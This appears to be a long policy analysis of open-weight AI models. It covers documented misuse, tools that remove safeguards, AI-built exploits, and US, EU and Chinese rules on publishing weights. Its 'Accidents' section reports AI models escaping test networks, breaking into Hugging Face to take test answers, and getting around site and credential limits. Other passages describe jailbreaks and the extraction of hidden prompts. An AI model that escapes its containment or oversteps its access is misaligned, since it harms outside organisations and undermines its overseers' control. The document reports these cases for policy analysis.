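Tests estimate what a model could help someone do, while real cases show what people have done, but only where somebody noticed and could tell which model was involved. Bengio and colleagues report that scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Investigators also know far more about the misuse of closed models than of open ones, which makes the two hard to compare.

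### Sexual images

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular real people. Of these models, 96% depicted women, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making such a model takes about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. The researchers could trace the models easily, because each works only on top of a published image model such as Stable Diffusion. They could not count the pictures people made, though many of the models carried sexual labels.

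Tracing a picture to the model that generated it usually requires access to the computer that was used. When US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with producing thousands of sexual images of children, they relied on evidence from his laptop to show that he had used Stable Diffusion.

Closed models can do this kind of damage too if their developers allow it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's closed model, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The group could make this estimate because Grok posted the images publicly.

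xAI restricted the feature within weeks. Civitai, the site that offered most of the 35,000 open models, banned models of real people in May 2025, but the copies people had already downloaded still work. In June 2026, Transformer found similar tools on Hugging Face aimed at senior US politicians. (The EU has since banned "nudification" apps.)

### Fraud and hacking

A scam email looks much the same whichever model wrote it, so investigators have mostly identified the model when criminals built it into a tool. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling as WormGPT, a name for models that will write scam emails and malicious code. Its researchers got both to reveal their hidden instructions and found that one ran on Mistral's open model Mixtral and the other used Grok through xAI's API. The findings don't show how many people the buyers defrauded.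 OpenAI could see more of a job scam it reported that June because the scammers had used its own service, and it banned their accounts.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found that an open model had been used in a real attack. Emails to government officials carried a program that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, running on Hugging Face's servers, to generate commands for collecting files. The team identified the model from its name in the program's code and attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Such evidence can mislead. A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware using gpt-oss, but the ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. An attacker who uses a model only for help with preparation leaves no such trace.

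Closed developers have published much more detailed accounts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to two campaigns that Anthropic detected in 2025. In one, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded. An outside company, Gambit Security, uncovered another case, in which a hacker used Claude for about a month to steal data from Mexican government agencies. Saxe worries that criminals running a capable model privately could do the same, and no developer could ban them.

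Attackers may not need their own hardware. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Attackers can hijack access to both open and closed models, so this case does not count against either.

### Counting models without safeguards

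Many people remove the safeguards from open models and share the modified versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a later search. The researchers collected 17,727 candidates by keyword and had GPT-5 sort them, which left 12,360 repositories (sets of files published together). These included 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies and 178 datasets. At 872 a month, more than 14,000 new models would have appeared between the two counts, which is more than the later search found in total. The studies therefore probably define the term differently, and the difference between their totals is a poor guide to growth.

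The compressed copies make up two thirds of the total. They need less memory, so more people can run them, and they stay online even if Hugging Face deletes the original.

The models in the 2025 study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14%. The later study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. People clearly use these models, but it may be that few of them are criminals. Some write fiction or test security, and others dislike refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the developer of Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, as saying that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine".

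Some uploaders are more open about their models' purpose. Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 whose page describes it as built for offensive hacking. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access, and in October it removed another version with a similar description. It left up other models by the same person and did not explain why it treated them differently.

### Attacks built from published security fixes

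When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the "patch gap", an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people still using the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself. The team gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the fastest in 12 hours. Each attack would have let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened a prepared web page.

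Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The research cost over $100,000 in total, or about $17,000 for each version, and a real attacker would also have to pay for some preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent about the same amount again. On the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

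None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch AI, including Zhipu, blocked the work. The team had described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

A closed model had done something similar months earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Only Anthropic's selected partners could use Mythos Preview, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak even before anyone alters them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's experience also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

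A working attack is only one step towards harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes that a criminal would also have to get people to visit the page. That is a real obstacle, though criminals regularly overcome it.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

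The evidence for closed models is stronger because it includes repairs. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Zhipu's figure counts discoveries, which protect nobody until the flaws are fixed. Attackers can also study published fixes, so Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

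An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides the best evidence that defenders sometimes need an open model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into its systems over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the company did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the log to an outside provider.

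Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run themselves before they need it. It did not take its experience as an argument against safeguards on closed models. Closed developers can partly solve the problem by approving security teams in advance, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face, but a company that has not applied when an attack begins may have to wait for approval.

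### Accidents

Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full skill, and the test network had no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke in and took them.

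Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of the company's own accidents, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder accidents. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a credential, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic judged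 the real-world impact minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Open models can also behave this way. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) cites a report by independent researchers that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment. Tse and colleagues know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. But everyone who runs an agent on an open model has to contain it, and few of them have a security team like OpenAI's, which still failed to contain its agent.

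### Why few reports do not mean little harm

The number of known cases depends on how much misuse there is and on how easily people can detect it:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone notices, identifies the model and reports it

Suppose criminals misuse open and closed models 1,000 times each. If people record 20% of the closed cases and 1% of the open ones, there will be 200 reports about closed models and 10 about open ones, although the true numbers are equal. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real percentages.)

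The Hugging Face attack shows how large the difference can be. Hugging Face had a record of 17,000 actions, but could not tell which model had attacked it, or whether that model was open or closed. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and said so. If the attacker had run an open model on private servers, Hugging Face might never have identified the model.

The developer of an open model cannot see how people use the copies they run themselves. Tse and colleagues add that a closed developer can put hidden marks in the images and text its model produces, which would help investigators, but that users of an open model can remove such marks. Modified versions of a model make tracing even harder. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that people have modified at least twice.

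Reports about closed models are incomplete too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of Claude's tests and found three of its four accidents. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August, because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Developers that search or publish less will look safer than Anthropic without being safer.

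Looking for damage can get around this bias, because damage should be visible even when nobody can identify the model responsible. In early October, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little sign of new harm and concluded that the world would have coped if Mythos had leaked in April. Then came "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical software flaws, along with more reports of hacks. Lambert largely stands by his argument but is now nervous about it.

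The October wave does not settle the question, because an announcement means only that someone has found a flaw, and many of the people who find flaws are defenders. Computers that police seize from criminal groups would provide better evidence, since they show which models the groups used. If most of them contained open models, that would suggest that the present record badly understates the misuse of open models. If investigators instead kept finding accounts with closed services, the fear of private models would look exaggerated.

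### The wider safety arguments

Outside scrutiny is the best-supported safety argument for openness. Researchers used models with public weights to show how easily people can undo safety training. But scrutiny can also help attackers. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals controls whether it refuses a request. The finding helped explain why safeguards are fragile, but it is also the basis for many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about them.

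Supporters also argue that AI is safer when more people control it, because a handful of companies with the only strong models could use them against the public interest, or a government could take control of them. The June block on Claude Fable 5 and Hugging Face's trouble with closed models show that depending on a few suppliers causes real problems, but not that open models would restrain a company that abused its power.

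Open development is also fairly concentrated. Tse and colleagues point out that a few companies train most of the base models, so a flaw in one model can spread to thousands of products. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face.

The main argument against open release is proliferation, meaning that dangerous abilities spread to people nobody has vetted. There is good evidence, including AISI's hacking tests, that these abilities spread within months. The evidence that their spread leads to serious harm is much weaker, except for sexual images. A mistaken release also does more harm because nobody can recall published weights.

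In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts both dangers but argues that an American ban would make things worse, because Chinese models with weaker safeguards would spread in place of American ones. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove and to spread them through its own open models. The case against a ban is persuasive, since it would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer, but researchers have not yet built the safeguards that Hedlin's proposal depends on.

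Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. That may well be right in the long run, but delay can still be valuable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, and defenders used that time to find thousands of flaws. They will also have to deliver repairs faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, while GLM-5.3 took less than two days to turn a fix into an attack.

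## Keeping publication lawful in the United States and the European Union

Developers can publish weights in both the United States and the European Union without asking permission. The American rules are mostly voluntary or unpublished, and the government could change them quickly. The European rules are statutory and become much stricter for models above a computing threshold. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, is a useful test case because it came out after both sets of rules had taken effect.

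### Access before release in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before a model is published, and it has no provisions on open weights.

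On August 4, officials briefed the leading AI companies on the testing framework that puts the order into practice. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha, officials said Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too.

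Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that these accounts come from anonymous sources and that the White House does not intend to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. An open-weight developer therefore can't look up the rule that exempts it. Xinhua adds that an exempt model might still face review if its capabilities increase sharply.

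Testing is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that testing is voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls.

MacCarthy also objects to the exemption. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from testing. The criticism is fair because the exemption leaves out the models whose flaws are hardest to correct after release. CAISI tests some open models anyway, including Kimi K3, but their developers do not have to wait for the results.

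### Why export controls do not cover published weights

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain software or technical information abroad, but its regulations exempt material that is available to the public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the rule did not apply to open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

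Under US export rules, an open model now has more legal protection than a closed one. The 18-day block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a Commerce Department letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis was doubtful, because customers of a hosted model receive answers, not the weights.

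A developer is more exposed just before publication. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to the weights themselves probably counts as a release of technology, and Commerce can impose a licence requirement by confidential letter. A letter that arrived the day before a planned publication could stop it, at least until a court ruled.

Commerce can also narrow the exception by changing its own regulations. It has already done this for files that let a 3D printer make a gun, so it controls those files even after someone posts them online.

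### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether the models are open or closed. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan's security requirement applies to unreleased weights, so a developer can publish its weights without breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has broadly similar requirements.

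Meta's revenue is far above the limit, so it would have all the duties for Muse Spark Open if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was below the limit, so it would have fewer duties.

Most of these duties are paperwork, which a developer can complete before it gives up control of the model. The laws could still face a constitutional challenge. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the right to free speech, and call California an early test case.

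### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, Kimi K3 prompted the most serious American threat so far against open-weight developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and addition to the Entity List were both possible. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to anyone on that list.

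The US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its export restriction list in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that this would effectively have stopped American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. It isn't obvious how, because the list restricts what people send to a listed company, and downloading a model doesn't send the company anything. Treasury sanctions can ban a wider range of dealings, but the law behind them has an exception for "informational materials", which might include model weights.

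The industry replied on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the letter's leader, while Willison says Microsoft organised it. Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Meta, Google and OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that publication is irreversible, but they think that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, pay for shared data and testing tools, and address improper distillation through targeted laws. Many of them sell chips, host open models or build products on them, so the letter also reflects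 their commercial interests.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little because criminals and foreign armies would keep using them. He instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

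Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The hacking evidence is of limited use here because software companies can release fixes within days.

Critics question Anthropic's motives because closed developers would benefit from rules that made open releases harder. Some, including Trump adviser David Sacks, call this regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes Anthropic's worries about hacking seriously but thinks restricting access may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but compulsory tests would also apply to its own models, and its objection to a ban on business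 use protects some of its cheapest competitors.

By late November, the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. It was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Officials hoped this would embarrass some companies into stopping. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support inside the government.

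Such a rule would not stop anyone from publishing weights, but it could reduce the number of American customers. Officials would have to decide whether the rule covered derivatives, since many American open models are adapted from Chinese ones. A short factual notice is easier to defend in court than a ban, because American courts give governments more freedom to require accurate commercial information than to suppress speech.

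### What an open licence changes in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and were trained at large scale. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, as the French consultancy inno3 explains.

Publishing such a model under an open licence exempts its developer from some duties. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.2*. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

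| Duty | Open licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
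| Notify the Commission about the model | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

The usual estimate of training computation shows which open models would lose the exemption:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (in training) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
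| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek V3 was at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B on many tests, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. The computation threshold is therefore a rough guide to danger, and developers who train efficiently face fewer duties under it. But it lets developers work out their duties before training begins, which they couldn't do if those duties depended on a test of the finished model.

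People who fine-tune a model rarely take on these duties. They may become the provider of a new model if they use more than a third of the original training computation, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A third of DeepSeek V3's training computation would cost roughly $1.7 million in rented H100 time.

### Muse Spark Open under the European rules

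Muse Spark Open probably fails two conditions of the exemption. It is newer than Llama 3.1 405B and has twice as many parameters, so its training very likely passed the computing threshold. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users, and Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold for hosts is a similar restriction.

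Kimi K3's licence has the same kind of clause. Developers that earn money from hosts through their licences may therefore lose the European exemption, even for small models. CADE adds that a developer must not monetise the exempt model. If regulators applied that to a paid API offered alongside a free download, many independent open-weight companies would not qualify.

Meta therefore has to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It can show compliance by following an official Code of Practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it would have to use its own methods and persuade regulators that they are adequate.

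These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, as AI Tech Connect describes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is about $6 billion for Meta. For Zhipu, the €15 million figure applies, and it equals roughly a sixth of the company's 2025 revenue. (Models that were already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.)

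The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, mostly concerns other parts of the Act. It delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, adds new bans and expands the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office alone now supervises AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office would therefore supervise both Muse Spark Open and any chatbot Meta built on it. The business federation FEDIL warns its members not to mistake the delays for a general slowdown in enforcement.

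### Whether publishing weights is free speech

Any American restriction on publishing weights will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

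*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that these cases do not protect weights. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read a list of billions of numbers. People mainly use weights to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein accepts exceptions for restrictions that might violate users' own rights by stopping them from using a model at all, and for weights published as a political protest.

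Civil-liberties groups and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla disagree, and told the US government in 2024 that controls on publishing weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion. They have a point, because researchers do exchange weights to study how models work and to repeat each other's experiments. But people can learn from almost any object by taking it apart. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock, which is the best explanation of how it works, but that does not make it speech.

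Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled. Even if weights are speech, the government could probably restrict them because of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order banning its distribution.

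A rule based on a measured ability to cause harm would be easier to defend than one against Chinese models in general. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok, mainly because the app could expose Americans' data to China. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a Chinese model running on an American company's own server, because the model does not have to send data to China.

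### Licensing above a capability threshold

The strictest of the main proposals would require a powerful model to pass a safety test before publication. Amodei wants the tests to be compulsory, and MacCarthy would ban models that fail. Guancha reports that Bessent has suggested leaving the reviews to an independent body modelled on the one American brokers use to regulate themselves. Companies would have a large say in that body, so closed developers might set the standard for their open competitors.

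The US government could enforce a licensing requirement against Meta but not against Moonshot, whose weights Americans could still download from abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Just Security argues that an outright American shutdown of open-weight work could push users towards Chinese models. A strict licensing requirement could have the same effect without an international agreement on testing.

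Licensing also faces the most serious free-speech objection, because it would let the government stop publication in advance. When American states licensed films, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not courts eventually require them. This is sensible because a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal would also help protect developers from political interference.

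Applying the same tests to open and closed models would still affect open models more. A closed model can pass because filters block its dangerous answers, while an open one would have to be safe even after users removed every safeguard. This reflects a real difference in risk, but a licence would therefore limit how capable open models could be. If that limit were close to the abilities of today's open models, developers would soon have no new models they could lawfully publish.

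### Limits on hosts

MacCarthy would enforce a ban mainly through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy compares banned models to other illegal material, which people can still find but most companies avoid.

This could work reasonably well for the largest models, which few people can run without a host, but much less well for a model that fits on a gaming computer. People abroad could also copy the files to sites outside American control. Copies of the DVD program in the *Corley* case stayed online around the world long after the court's order.

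A government could restrict model downloads or the rental of computers to run models. Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model would destroy "the core of open access", as Just Security puts it in an article on export controls. Checks on customers who rent enough chips to run a very large model would affect far fewer people. They would also be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because renting out computers is mainly a commercial service.

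Such checks are therefore the most practical of these restrictions, though they would not stop a hostile government or a criminal group with its own servers. They would also become less useful as cheaper hardware let more people run powerful models at home.

### A safe harbour from liability

A safe harbour would protect developers from lawsuits if they met agreed conditions. A developer of open weights might have to run a worst-case test, in which it fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, and publish the results. It would then not be liable for what others did with modified copies. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would similarly protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their products if they published technical documentation.

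This approach does not depend on preventing copying, so it would work just as well after the model files had spread abroad. It also raises few free-speech problems, since nobody would need permission to publish. But a victim might have nobody to sue if the person who misused the model was anonymous or bankrupt. Weak conditions would also protect careless developers, so the quality of the required tests would matter more than the protection itself.

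The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour from competition law instead. Leading laboratories want permission to cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This could produce a steady supply of American open models, but only if the laboratories valued cooperation more than the sales they would lose.

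### How law could end open release without a ban

Liability could make publication too risky even if it remained legal. If courts held developers responsible for every copy of their models, a company that served a quarter of its model's traffic would earn money from only that quarter but could be sued over all of it. It would face four times as much legal risk per dollar of revenue as a closed developer.

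A new EU directive that makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, is due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect university projects more than companies such as Meta. It also makes anyone who substantially modifies a product responsible for the new version, so the original developer should not be liable for every derivative.

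Unclear duties can have a similar effect, because a company's lawyers may advise against publishing if they can't tell what the law requires. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from companies in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The secret American framework creates similar uncertainty, because officials could extend it to open models without publishing a new rule.

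The most serious legal threat to open-weight publication is a requirement that only developers who keep control of their models can meet. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause serious harm. No open-weight developer could have strongly guaranteed that. In Europe, the Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Meta could not fully comply with such an order for its open-weight models. If regulators decided that a model is adequately safe only if its developer can recall it, no model above the computing threshold could lawfully be open. Regulators could avoid this by judging developers on what they tested, removed and documented before publication.

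The first signs of trouble would be licences that exclude European users, or American companies publishing only models just below a legal threshold. Developers could also do either for commercial reasons, so the reasons they give would matter. An order from the AI Office to recall a published model would be much clearer evidence.

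## China's rules on releasing weights abroad

Chinese rules matter more to the developers of Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen than American or European law, because the developers are based in China. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could cut off much of the world's supply of new open weights. In October it proposed export controls that would cover the strongest Chinese models, but it also proposed automatic licences for open releases. Chinese companies continued to publish weights after the proposal.

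Governments elsewhere have built on open weights too. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the teams behind 40 of those disclose how they build them. Twenty-three of those 40 start at least partly from an existing open-weight model.

### Why Beijing has favoured open release

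*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces the policy largely to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. When Chinese developers publish their models, programmers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for the shortage. Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei can adapt its chips and software to any model whose weights it has. Liang said it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

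China also gains influence abroad by releasing free models. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang see access to models as the main thing China offers the organization's members. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

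Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing weights. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. One of its directors, Li Zixuan, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

Chinese officials also want ministries, banks and the army to be able to run models offline, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Giving the weights to Chinese users would achieve this without publishing them on Hugging Face, so Beijing could restrict foreign downloads and keep the benefit.

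### Why it now hesitates

One of Beijing's worries is hacking, and models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed it by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, since few people can run the largest models at a dangerous scale and the United States already has better ones. The first reason underestimates criminals, who can rent a large enough server by the hour.

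Webster argued in August that hacking risks could eventually turn Beijing against open release. At the time, Chinese models were well behind the best closed ones in British and American tests. AISI has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so officials have less reason to feel safe. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause such a change, because the state already monitors the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese people.

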